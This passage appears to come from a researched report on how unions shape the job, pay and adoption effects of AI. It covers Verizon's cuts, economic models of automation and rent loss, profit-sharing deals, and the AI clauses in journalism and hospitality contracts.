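When sales responded very strongly to lower prices, firms grew so much that the total loss was less than one job. A ban on dismissals prevented about 60% of the loss when the response was moderate, but only about 40% when it was weak. An insurer is probably closer to the weak case, because people don't buy more car insurance when it gets slightly cheaper. A union there could protect its current members by preventing dismissals, but more than half of the job losses would still occur through reduced hiring.

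The model contains no unions, and its wages never change. In reality, people who could not find work might accept lower pay, which would lead some firms to hire them instead of using AI. The model also has an effectively unlimited supply of AI applicants, so it probably better represents a future in which AI can do most of a job than one in which AI only helps with parts of it.

### Verizon

Verizon, the largest American wireless carrier, has both unionised and non-union staff, so the two groups can be compared within one firm. In November 2025 the company planned to cut about 15,000 jobs, which it said was to reduce costs.

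Verizon's new chief executive, Dan Schulman, said that "cost reductions will be a way of life" at the company (Paoli, 2025, *Verizon will cut about 15,000 jobs*). On 20 November Verizon began cutting more than 13,000 jobs. According to Newsday, a spokesperson said these jobs made up about 20% of its management workforce, which has no union. *Verizon Begins Layoffs Aimed at 20% Cut in Nonunion Staff* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) also reported a cut of up to a fifth in the non-union workforce.

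If the 13,000 jobs cut were 20% of "management", that group had about 65,000 people in a company with nearly 100,000 full-time employees, so it must have included many people who didn't manage anyone. Spreading the same cuts evenly across the company would have removed about 13% of jobs in every group.

Verizon's unionised staff fared better. In March 2026 they ratified contract extensions that run until August 2030. CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026) lists wage increases among the gains and describes the deal as having "no givebacks".

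The union contracts may not explain the difference, because the two groups probably did different work and Schulman had a particular complaint about management. Umoh (2026), in *Inside Dan Schulman's war on the old Verizon*, reported that some decisions had needed 35 signatures. A chief executive who wanted to remove layers of approval would have cut management jobs regardless of the union contracts.

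AI's part in the cuts is just as uncertain. Verizon's consumer business had lost a net 414,000 monthly-contract phone lines in the first nine months of 2025, and Schulman blamed high costs and complicated operations in his memo to staff. The company's plans for AI became more prominent later. A year after the layoffs, Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer service* (2026) reported his expectations for the technology.

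Verizon's shops might offer a fairer comparison, because unionised and non-union staff there do similar work. In July 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 3,000 jobs in its shops and transfer 274 shops to independent operators (Stan, 2026, *Verizon cuts 3,000 retail jobs as AI replaces customer service*). Many of the affected workers were likely to keep their jobs under the new owners, so the cuts were partly a change of employer.

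CWA District 1's *2026 Summary of Agreement in Principle Between CWA and Verizon* (2026) claims that unionised shop workers in Brooklyn have the best job protections of any Verizon Wireless workers in the country. If those shops lost fewer jobs than similar ones nearby, that would be better evidence than the cuts in management, but Brooklyn has too few shops for the comparison to be conclusive.

Unionised workers can also bear the cuts, as Yale's clerical union says its members do. A contract that makes dismissals difficult offers little protection when an employer shrinks its workforce by not filling vacancies.

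## Pay when work is automated

Workers who keep their jobs when work is automated can still end up being paid less. A union might prevent pay cuts and downgrading, win workers a share of the productivity gains, accept lower pay in return for job security, or raise severance for those who leave. Most measurements come from American wage data and German plants with robots. The evidence on AI consists of a few recent agreements and an economic model.

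### Why firms automate well-paid jobs

An employer has the most to gain from automating a job that pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay a rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or a firm's decision to pay well so that staff work hard. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant work is not a rent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation destroys these rents and can leave the economy worse off. Suppose an agent at the imaginary insurer earns 66 a year (in thousands, as before) and could earn only 50 elsewhere. If a system can do the job for 64, the insurer saves 2 and the agent loses 16, so together they are 14 worse off. The insurer pays 64 to free up labour worth 50 elsewhere. If it could hire agents at 50, it would not buy the system.

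Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. In their account, high pay already leads firms to create too few of these jobs, even though the work is worth more than what the same people would do elsewhere, and automation removes more of them.

To test this, they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and immigrant status. They then estimated how much of each group's work was automated between 1980 and 2016. They started with the fall in labour's share of income in 49 industries and kept the part that robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery could explain. They assigned most of that loss to the groups that specialised in each industry's routine jobs.

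When one group of workers lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks to automation than another, its average hourly pay fell by about 19% relative to the other group. Part of this fall affected the whole group, because displaced workers competed for the remaining jobs. Only workers who had rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, could lose them, so the researchers compared workers within each group. In their simplest estimates, pay fell by about 16% among the lower-paid members of the group and by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. It fell less at the very top, probably because machines could not do some of the best-paid jobs. By this method, lost rents account for about a fifth of the fall in average pay.

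A second method was to check whether groups exposed to automation had moved out of high-rent jobs. The signs of a high-rent job were an industry and occupation that paid a group's members more than the group's average, a large fall in pay after losing the job, and a low quit rate. The estimates suggest that automated jobs had paid 19% to 45% more than the workers' alternatives, with a central figure of 35%. Adjusting for job quality with a 1977 survey made only a modest difference.

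Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the shift of workers into less valuable jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. The productivity figures are less certain than the wage results because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cut costs by 30% in every industry, a number that comes from industrial robots.

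The study found that industries with higher rents automated more, which supports the reasoning behind the wage mark-up rule. But it does not separate union pay from other rents, so it cannot show that unions caused more automation. Most of the fall in pay came through the wider labour market, where a union at a single firm has little influence.

Representation within a firm can have a larger effect on pay. In the German robot study by Findeisen and colleagues, works councils kept pay about 3.5% higher for workers in routine manual jobs, mainly by preventing cuts.

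### Trading pay for jobs

The agent in the example would keep the job if pay could fall far enough. An agent who offered to work for 63 would cost less than the system and still be 13 better off than elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results depend on pay not adjusting in this way. They find that automation pushed Americans out of high-rent jobs, which suggests that such pay cuts were too rare or too small to prevent it.

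Germany made more use of these agreements, through opening clauses that let a firm set terms below those in the sectoral agreement if the union consented. Staff might accept lower pay or longer hours in return for the firm's promise not to dismiss anyone for a set period.

Dustmann and colleagues argued in 2014 that works councils helped move pay decisions from industries to firms during Germany's jobs crisis of the mid-2000s, and that this raised employment. Findeisen and colleagues cite this argument but also quote a research survey that describes the effects of works councils as an open question. Firms usually seek concessions when they are in trouble, so it is hard to know how many jobs they would have cut otherwise.

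Falling AI prices weaken this protection, as they weaken severance. If the insurer's agents accept 63 to compete with a system that costs 64, a price cut of less than 2% would make the system equally cheap. The agents would therefore need a job guarantee with a fixed end date, and the insurer would be reluctant to give a long one if it expected AI to become much cheaper.

### The AI Layoff Trap

A pay cut that saves jobs at one firm may do less good if the whole industry makes it, because workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap*, the March 2026 paper by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, models an industry whose firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits. With the paper's illustrative numbers scaled to pay of 60 a year, and seven equal firms, the model works as follows:

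1. An AI system costs 18 a year per job, so replacing a worker saves 42.
2. Fitting the system into the business costs extra, and each further job is harder to automate. The extra cost is 6 by the time a firm has automated 10% of its jobs and 30 by the time it has automated half.
3. As in the earlier example, each displaced worker costs the industry 21 in sales, of which the firm that automated the job bears only 3.
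4. A firm deciding for itself therefore keeps automating until the extra cost reaches 39, which happens at 65% of jobs.
5. Firms that wanted to maximise their joint profit would count the full 21 and stop at 35%.

If all seven firms automate 65% of their jobs, each firm's yearly profit for each job it started with is about 1 higher than if none had automated. If they all stopped at 35%, it would be 3.7 higher. But if one firm stopped at 35% while its six rivals went to 65%, its profit would be 1.7 lower than if none had automated. A firm earns most by automating 65% of its jobs whatever its rivals do, so a voluntary agreement to automate less would not last.

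Falling wages may not solve the problem, even though displaced workers looking for jobs push pay down and make people cheaper relative to AI. The table applies the model's formulas to a lower wage and to two other ways of paying workers.

| | Jobs automated when firms decide separately | Jobs automated when firms maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of 60 | 65% | 35% |
| Pay of 40 | 33% | 13% |
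| Pay of 60, and workers receive 10% of profits | 65% | 35% |
| Pay of 60, and workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Pay of 60, and each displaced worker receives 10 in severance | 50% | 27% |

Cutting pay by a third saves nearly half of the threatened jobs, but it narrows the gap between the two columns only from 30 percentage points to 20. The gap closes completely only when pay falls to about 19, barely above the price of the AI system. The one-third cut also lowers workers' average income from 33 to 31, including what displaced workers earn or receive elsewhere.

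Profit-sharing has almost no effect because it hardly changes what a firm gains from automating one more job. Severance has a much larger effect because a firm pays it only when it displaces someone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would close the gap entirely. In this example, the tax would be 18 per automated job, equal to the sales rivals lose.

These results depend heavily on who spends money and where. The basic model assumes owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. With the example's numbers, the problem would disappear if they spent half their profits there. It would also disappear if displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well as their old ones. The example assumes they recover only 30% of their lost income. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

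The model assumes that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. That is hard to accept for a single industry such as insurance. It is more reasonable for the whole economy, but at that scale a government or central bank could support spending, and the model includes neither. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a one-industry model understates the problem, because layoffs also reduce sales in other industries.

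The paper suggests looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, but accepts that too few workers have been displaced so far for this pattern to show. For now, the model is a warning about what could happen if layoffs came faster than new jobs.

### Agreements that share the gains

Workers can sometimes bargain for part of a firm's profits. *Productivity and wage effects of firm‑level collective agreements*, a study of Belgian firms, found that agreements between a firm and its workers raised both productivity and pay. They raised pay by more than productivity only in industries with few competitors, where firms had larger profits to share. The study did not look at automation.

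The largest recent payments come from SK hynix, a South Korean company that makes memory chips for AI data centres. In 2025 it agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into staff bonuses. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reported that this made about 33,000 employees eligible for around 700 million won ($512,000) each. However, the profits come from selling chips, not from automating the employees' work.

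Sharing a fixed percentage of profit gives a firm less reason to automate than an equivalent pay rise. Suppose the insurer's 400 agents earn 60 each a year, and the union can win them 6 more. If the union takes the money as a pay rise, a system costing 64 per job saves the insurer 2 per job. If the insurer instead pays 2,400 of its profit into a bonus pool, the remaining agents still share the full pool when one is replaced, so the insurer saves only the basic pay of 60, which is less than the system costs.

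The drawback is that agents who stay gain when colleagues leave. If the insurer cut 150 jobs and the pool stayed the same, each remaining agent's bonus would rise from 6 to 9.6, so members with secure jobs would have less reason to oppose the cuts.

A promise to share profits may not last either. SK hynix had promised to pay its bonuses in cash for ten years, but a year later it sought to pay 60% in shares. The production workers' unions rejected that plan, and in September 2026 they accepted an even split between cash and shares. Only 57% of voters approved, and some employees formed a new union in protest. The deal also lets the company defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss. Shareholders have sued the chief executive, arguing that the company needed their approval for bonuses linked to profit.

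Hyundai Motor's talks dealt with automation more directly. The company plans to use humanoid robots at its factory in Georgia, in the United States, from 2028 and later at its other plants. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reported a tentative agreement in August with the company's South Korean union. It included:

- an extra 100,000 won ($72) a month in basic pay
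- a bonus of more than four months' salary
- a further payment of 12.5 million won
- an increase in the retirement age from 60 to 65, if the law changes.

Hyundai also said that the two sides agreed to share information about new projects and that both saw AI and robotics as essential to the company's survival. The union had strong leverage, since its strikes that year reduced production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles. But the reported payments do not depend on savings from the robots. The 12.5 million won payment alone is more than the rise in basic pay would add up to over ten years, so most of the money does not permanently raise the cost of employing someone.

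Ireland's government has used a pay deal to seek support for new technology. The deal raises pay by 10.75% over 33 months for about 400,000 public employees, according to The Irish Times' *Public pay deal will be reviewed if economy deteriorates* (2026). That is a little under 4% a year, and inflation will offset part of it. The Irish Times' *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation* (2026) put the cost at €5 billion and reported that the deal also allows rosters covering all seven days of the week in some cases.

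The unions and the government had already acknowledged that public services should make the most of AI and process automation in their previous agreement, the Government of Ireland's *Better Public Services & Public Sector Pay Agreement*. Before the latest deal, Fórsa, the largest public sector union, told members that unions were seeking protection from AI's effects on work. Its members approved the deal with 77.8% in favour on a turnout of 87%, according to Fórsa's *Public Sector Deal* (2026). Other unions, including Siptu, had not yet decided when The Irish Times' *Country's largest public sector union votes to accept national pay deal* (2026) appeared in December. The deal gives staff a set pay rise for cooperating with change, whether or not AI saves any money.

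Shorter hours are another way to share gains, but workers often give up pay to get them. About a million Swedish white-collar workers gained an extra paid day off in 2026, and their unions gave up a 0.5% pay rise to fund it, according to WageIndicator's *Sweden* (2026). One day is roughly 0.4% of a working year, so the workers covered its full cost. In Germany, an agreement reached by the metalworkers' union IG Metall raises annual income by 2.5% and lets staff take the increase as a shorter week instead, which would cut about an hour from a 40-hour week. Neither deal appears to be a response to AI, but either could be a model for sharing its gains.

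### When the employer sets the terms

Firms without a union do not have to negotiate or publish agreements like these, so it is harder to find out how AI has affected pay there. A firm can freeze pay or move staff to a lower grade without giving AI as the reason. Few cases of either seem to be well documented, but both may happen more often than the records show.

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block along with Salesforce, a software company that replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. American federal law gives private-sector workers no general right to severance, so unless a contract promises it, the employer decides whether to pay any and how much. In Germany, by contrast, a works council can often have a conciliation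 committee impose compensation.

### Severance as a form of pay

Severance replaces part of the rents a displaced worker loses. If the insurer's agent goes from a job paying 66 to one paying 50, severance of 40 covers the loss for two and a half years. If pay in the new job never catches up, an agent with ten years left to work would recover only a quarter of the loss.

For workers at risk, severance can be worth more than a pay rise. If all 400 of the insurer's agents face the same risk, each has a 37.5% chance of being among the 150 who lose their jobs. The promise of 40 in severance is then worth 15 on average, as much as two and a half years of a 10% pay rise. Some journalists' unions have negotiated severance terms that apply specifically to AI.

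Of the four effects, protection against pay cuts has the best measured evidence, but that evidence comes from robot use in German plants and covers only some of the workers. The Belgian study and the earlier one of Italian firms show that workers can obtain a share of profits, but neither isolates the profits from automation. The evidence for trading pay for jobs comes from Germany in the 2000s, when several other things were also changing. Unions can clearly negotiate severance, but no one has measured how much more displaced workers receive because of them.

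## Whether unions delay or reshape the adoption of AI

Economists disagree about how unions affect a firm's decision to invest in AI. Fear that a union will later demand a share of the returns, known as hold-up, should make the firm invest less, while higher union pay gives it more reason to automate. Workers who have a say might also help the firm choose better systems and get more out of them. In data on robot use, countries with strong labour rights and workplaces with staff representatives mostly automate at least as much as others. The most direct evidence on AI comes from American companies, which seem to invest more cautiously after their workers unionise.

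### Robots across countries

Presidente compared the number of industrial robots per worker in 35 OECD countries between 1993 and 2013. He measured workers' strength with an index of legal rights, including the right to bargain, the extension of agreements to non-union firms, and workers' say in management decisions. Countries that scored higher had more robots per worker.

Presidente concluded that labour institutions predict 30% of the variation in robots per worker, but that is their share of the variation explained by a statistical model. The model, which includes the index of labour institutions, ageing, income, population and schooling, explains 57% of all the variation, and 40% without the index. The index therefore adds 17 percentage points, or about a sixth of all the variation.

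The link was strongest in industries with large sunk costs, such as cars and chemicals. To measure these costs, Presidente looked at how much second-hand equipment each industry bought in the United States, since firms cannot easily resell highly specialised machines. A 2022 version of the study found that labour-friendly institutions were associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.4 new robots per thousand workers each year in these industries, compared with an average of about 0.5 new robots across all industries. Total investment per worker in the industries with high sunk costs was about 26% lower in countries whose constitutions protect labour rights. Both results fit the hold-up model.

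Union density, however, had no reliable link with robots in these industries. The laws behind the index hardly change, so Presidente could not check whether firms bought more robots after a country strengthened workers' rights. National figures also do not show whether the firms that bought robots had unions. Countries with strong labour rights may simply have larger car plants, which suit robots better. Presidente accepts that the evidence does not establish cause.

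### Robots and digital tools in European workplaces

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, compared individual workplaces using a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European establishments. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than comparable workplaces without one. About 7% of all workplaces had robots, so the difference is roughly a fifth. Workplaces with such a body were also 3.8 percentage points more likely to use digital tools for analysing data, which 45% of all workplaces had.

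Presidente argues that firms automate to escape workers' bargaining power, but Belloc and colleagues found signs of cooperation instead. Past strikes did not explain the link between representation and technology. The link disappeared once they accounted for staff influence over training, working hours and the organisation of work. It was also stronger where wages were set centrally, which left workplace bodies with less influence over pay. Representatives may help a firm retrain people and redesign jobs, which makes new equipment more useful.

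The survey covered each workplace only once, so it cannot show whether worker representation or robots came first. Workers may organise because their employer has bought robots, or well-run firms may be more likely to have both. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), tried to solve this by using industry-wide wage agreements, which make workplace representation more likely. But these agreements can also raise pay, which gives firms a separate reason to buy robots.

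A legal threshold in Italy provides a better test. Workers there can set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees, so Belloc and colleagues compared firms just above and below that size. Representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by about 6 percentage points and had no clear effect on robots, hiring or departures. The results changed somewhat with the statistical method and may not apply to a company with hundreds of employees.

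It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI. The 2020 version treated data analysis as a form of AI, but the later one called it an advanced digital tool and acknowledged that managers might have understood the question broadly. One manager might have been thinking of machine learning and another of a sales dashboard.

German studies of digital technology give mixed results. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others, which found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many jobs were physically demanding. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel found no significant connection between works councils and digitalisation. Just over 10% of the most digitalised firms had a council, compared with 9.7% of much less digitalised firms.

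Burdin, Dughera and colleagues found in *Contested Transparency* (2023) that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use digital monitoring, even though staff have an obvious reason to oppose it. Representatives may agree to the software in return for limits on how managers use the data. If so, even representatives with the power to veto a technology might change how a firm uses it rather than block it.

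### AI investment after American workers unionise

Park, Lee and colleagues studied how AI investment changed at American public companies after their workers unionised in *Labor Unions and AI Investment*. They used data on companies' staff to measure AI investment. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues developed a measure of this kind in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They identified AI-related skills from job advertisements, then used résumés to count the employees who had them. If the number of employees with these skills at a 1,000-person company rises from 20 to 50, its measured AI investment rises from 2% to 5% of staff.

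Park and colleagues compared changes over several years, which controls for permanent differences between companies. They found that unionisation was associated with more cautious AI investment, especially where employees felt their jobs were insecure and where AI was more likely to disrupt the company's operations. They interpret this to mean that unions make companies examine AI projects more closely when workers are worried about them. An earlier version, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, describes the same pattern as resistance that "constrains" investment. The public abstracts of both versions give the direction of the effects but not their size.

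Workers may unionise because they expect the company to automate, or because it is in trouble and would have cut its AI budget even without a union. Measuring staff skills is also better at detecting AI use in companies that build it than in those that rent it. An insurer, for example, could install a vendor's voice bot without hiring any AI specialists.

The study also found that AI investment was more strongly linked to higher company value at unionised companies. This was clearest at companies with good labour relations, where employees took an active part and felt secure in their jobs. Cooperation could explain this, which would fit the argument for worker voice.

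Choosing projects more carefully could produce the same result. Without a union, the insurer installs both the complaints system, which saves 2 a year per job, and the address system, which saves 15 (in thousands, as before). If bargaining adds a cost of 3 a year for each displaced agent, the insurer drops the complaints system and gains 12 from the address system. For one job of each type, its average gain per system rises from 8.5 to 12, but its total gain falls from 17 to 12. A higher average return on AI investments therefore does not mean that the union has made the company more valuable.

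### AI in German firms with works councils

Works councils have not stopped AI from spreading in Germany. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 440 firms with works councils and at least 50 employees. The share using AI in regular operations was 62%, up from 50% in a similar survey a year earlier. Among the 160 firms that took part in both surveys, growth was smaller in most business areas. Because the survey included only firms with councils, it cannot show whether AI would have spread faster without councils.

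Many councils also have less influence than their legal rights imply. Only 35% said management consulted them while planning new technology, and 53% were involved in introducing it. In firms that did not regularly involve the council, disputes arose over the length of pilots, outside experts and performance monitoring. In 28% of firms, council members said they and management disagreed about what counted as AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that cost may be one reason, because the employer pays for the council's AI expert.

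Among surveyed firms that reported productivity gains from AI, 82% used them to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to reduce overtime and 40% to cut staff (firms could give more than one answer). Managers may have underreported job cuts, and the survey does not show whether councils influenced these choices. But the number of firms with an agreement specifically about AI rose from 4 to 31 in a year, so more councils are at least negotiating over how their employer uses it.

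A council's control over official projects may also matter less if staff already use AI on their own. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* found that more than half of German employees use AI at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it. If agents paste customers' letters into a public chatbot, delaying the insurer's approved system does not keep AI out of the call centre and may leave its use less controlled.

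Better evidence may come from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project that runs until September 2028. It combines official company records with new employer surveys to study whether German councils affect what kind of AI a firm adopts and how the firm uses it.

### Why some unions strike and others negotiate

American unions mostly say they are willing to accept AI if workers have a role in introducing it, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). A union's response to a particular system may depend on how many of its members that system threatens.

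*Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) contrasts two unions. Dockworkers in Rotterdam shut down the port for 24 hours in January 2016 over automation plans and held several more strikes that year. In July they let the plans go ahead in return for job guarantees lasting into 2020. In 2018 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas, which represents housekeepers, cooks, porters and other resort staff, had its members' permission to strike but instead accepted a contract that provided for retraining and advance notice of automation.

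Parker attributes the difference to the range of occupations each union represents. When most members do similar work, a machine that replaces one of them could replace many others, so they have good reason to fight it. A union with many occupations also represents people who may benefit if automation makes the employer more profitable. Its leaders need the support of most members and have less to gain from a costly strike on behalf of a few.

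Suppose the insurer's bot threatens 150 call-centre jobs. In a union of only the 400 call-centre agents, that is 37.5% of members. In a union that also represents 1,600 claims handlers, clerks and technicians, it is 7.5%. Parker's theory predicts that the agents-only union would resist harder. But if the newest staff must be laid off first, the other 250 agents are safe, and even the agents-only union might accept the bot.

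Parker tested the theory on American unions between 1950 and 1975. Industrial unions with varied memberships cautiously accepted automation, while New York's newspaper typographers held it off for more than a decade. A determined union can therefore delay automation for a very long time, but two historical cases are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, dockworkers can strike more effectively than most workers because ships have few other places to unload.

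The Las Vegas settlement was also less peaceful than the contrast suggests. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) quotes a former president of UNITE HERE, the Culinary Union's parent union, as saying that technology was the last issue settled as the union prepared to strike. It was also the last issue in UNITE HERE's strike at Marriott hotels, which lasted more than 100 days. Union members at Marriott also do many different jobs, so a varied membership does not prevent strikes.

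Under the Las Vegas terms Harrison describes, management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before introducing it. The employer pays for training, and displaced workers have a right to severance and recall. Jobs the technology creates stay in the union. The terms cover software that changes a job as well as machines that replace workers.

That broad definition matters because much hotel technology changes jobs without removing them. One app assigned housekeepers one room at a time, so they had to push heavy carts back and forth along the same corridors. The housekeepers collected their own data and won back the right to plan their routes. When casinos introduced automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending work they still had to do. They won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, which made the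 machines unprofitable for the casinos. Both accounts come from a report by the union, which probably left out its failures.

American dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts took a harder line. They struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and stopped about half of the country's ocean shipping. The six-year contract they ratified in 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but lets employers introduce other new technology with agreed job protections. The Rotterdam deal also followed a strike and allowed some automation.

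A country can automate heavily even when unions strongly oppose a particular machine. South Korea has more industrial robots relative to its workforce than any other country, yet the Korea Times (2026) reported that its president had compared union resistance to Atlas, a humanoid robot, with the 19th-century Luddite movement.

### Who gains and who loses from delay

Delay is usually a cost to the employer and a benefit to the workers whose jobs are at risk. Whether it is worthwhile for both together depends on the system. Suppose negotiations hold up each of the insurer's systems for six months, and a displaced agent would earn 10 a year less until retirement:

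| System | Insurer's loss per job | Agent's gain | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints (saves 2 a year) | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Address changes (saves 15 a year) | 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

Delay leaves the two sides better off overall if the AI system is weak and worse off if it is good. If the worker would find an equally good job within a year, waiting only postpones the loss, unless the worker uses the time to retrain or look for work. A fixed notice period, like the one in Las Vegas, gives workers that time and lets the employer plan for it.

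Waiting can also benefit the employer if the system turns out not to work. In the German survey, 40 firms had dropped an AI application in IT after a pilot, and 21 had dropped one in human resources. A longer pilot costs little compared with dismissing agents and then rehiring them.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in European firms and did not reduce employment in the short run. Workers at these firms also earned more. If the insurer could expect similar results, delaying adoption by a year would cost it about 4% of a year's output, and its agents might miss out on higher pay.

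Bargaining can make up for some of that loss if it improves how the firm uses AI. Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms need to invest in training, data and software to get the full benefit, and German plants with works councils trained more of their staff when they adopted robots. Suppose a year of negotiation led to better training that raised the gain from 4% to 5%. The insurer would lose 4% of a year's output at first and then gain an extra 1% of output each year, so it would break even four years after introducing the system. If the negotiation produced only a longer pilot, the insurer would never recover the loss.

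The people most likely to lose from a long delay in adopting AI have no vote on it. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) conclude in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* that American unions' pay gains have often reduced investment, productivity and future job opportunities.

Some delay comes from involving workers too late and helps neither employers nor workers. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, advises them to bring in works councils early. It also recommends agreements that cover types of AI use instead of named products, so that they still apply when the firm changes its software. The Las Vegas union defined technology broadly for much the same reason, to avoid a new dispute over every app.

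## AI clauses in union contracts and how they have held up

An AI clause in a collective agreement governs how the employer may introduce or use AI. Most of the well-documented examples come from American journalism and entertainment. These clauses have changed a few decisions about which AI tools employers use and how they label the output. There is much less evidence that the clauses have saved jobs, partly because employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal.

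These clauses are spreading quickly. The NewsGuild, an American journalists' union that belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reported in *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* that just over two dozen agreements had AI language. CWA later put the number at 58, and the NewsGuild's president told Axios that it had reached 85 to 90. The count includes both contracts that forbid AI layoffs and contracts that only set up a committee. Most journalists have no union contract. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022.

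### Notice and consultation

The least demanding clauses require the employer to warn the union. The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025) quotes the guild's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, as saying that the company must give 60 days' notice of technology that will "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties. An employer with only this duty can give notice, wait 60 days and go ahead. It can also decide that a tool's impact is too small to require notice, as the imaginary insurer might if its software took over writing call summaries from its agents.

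It also matters whether the 60 days are counted back from the pilot or from the full launch. The insurer begins its pilot in April, so notice of the pilot would reach the union around the start of February, a month before managers sign with the vendor. Vox Media's contract promises notice of a tool's "actual implementation", according to TheWrap's *Vox Media Union Employees Ratify New 3-Year Contract*. If that wording excludes pilots, the insurer could use it to give notice only before the full launch.

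Consultation clauses require employers to discuss AI with the union. Technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days and won a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", which must meet twice a year if the union asks. The company can still proceed over the union's objections, and six months is long enough to test and launch a tool between meetings.

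In 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, reached an agreement covering AI with unions representing 62,000 workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reports that staff have a say at every stage, from choosing the problem to designing the tool and training people to use it. A small group of senior people sets the strategy, while thousands of front-line teams look for problems that AI could solve. Staff are involved earlier than in most consultation, but having a say does not necessarily mean they can block a tool.

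### A duty to bargain first

In 2023 the union at FT Specialist, a publisher of trade titles, wanted to bargain over new technology, while the company wanted only to discuss it, according to Poynter (2023). The final contract requires the company to discuss in advance any technology that "materially impacts" employees, and gives the union a right to "bargain expeditiously" over the effects on pay, benefits and working conditions.

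Under American law, a duty to bargain lasts until the two sides agree or reach deadlock. The FT Specialist clause requires bargaining only over a tool's effects, so under a clause like it, the insurer would have to negotiate over severance and workloads but could still install the bot. The PEN Guild's clause is stronger because it requires bargaining before the company introduces a tool, although the employer still does not have to agree to anything. The games company ZeniMax has accepted a similar duty.

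### Consent

A consent clause gives someone on the workers' side a veto, usually over a narrow matter. The Writers Guild of America East says the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, cannot let anyone train AI on its staff's work unless the use fits an agreed framework or an AI committee approves it. The clause does not restrict the group's other uses of AI.

Many newspaper contracts let reporters withhold their names from a story. In October 2026 journalists at two Ohio papers began a 14-day byline strike over a chatbot that summarises their coverage, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns*. They wanted the owner, USA Today Co., to pause the chatbot. A byline clause cannot force the company to do that, because it can keep running the chatbot and publish the stories without the reporters' names.

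### Promises not to replace staff

The wording of these promises varies widely. The New Republic's contract is among the strictest. It allows generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as the main one, and AI may not lead to layoffs, fill vacant positions or reduce pay. ABC News promised not to lay off *current* employees due to generative AI. Vox Media ruled out layoffs that result *solely* from it. Eastern Illinois University agreed not to eliminate posts through layoffs "as a direct result" of using such tools, according to a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026). The digital publisher Ziff Davis ruled out layoffs and cuts in base salary, according to Nieman Lab, but this does not protect bonuses or overtime.

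The table shows how three of these promises would probably apply to the insurer's 150 job cuts.

| What the insurer does | Vox Media wording | ABC News wording | New Republic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 150 agents and says the bot replaced them | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Dismisses 150 agents, citing both the bot and falling sales | Probably allowed | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
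| Leaves 150 posts empty as agents retire and gives their calls to the bot | Allowed | Allowed | Probably a breach |

A promise not to cut jobs "solely" because of AI offers little protection, because an employer that wants to cut jobs will usually have a second reason available. A promise not to cut jobs as a "direct result" of AI is similarly weak, because an employer could say that it cut the posts to pay for AI and not because AI had taken over the work. A ban on the equipment itself, like the one on fully automated cranes and vehicles in the American dockworkers' contract, avoids disputes over why the employer cut jobs.

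Unfilled posts are probably the larger gap, since a promise about layoffs doesn't stop an employer from leaving posts empty, which Yale's clerical union, Local 34-UNITE HERE, criticizes as "passive automation". In its report *Artificial University*, the union also says Yale broke a legal duty to involve staff in introducing AI, though this is one side's account of a dispute.

### Retraining and severance

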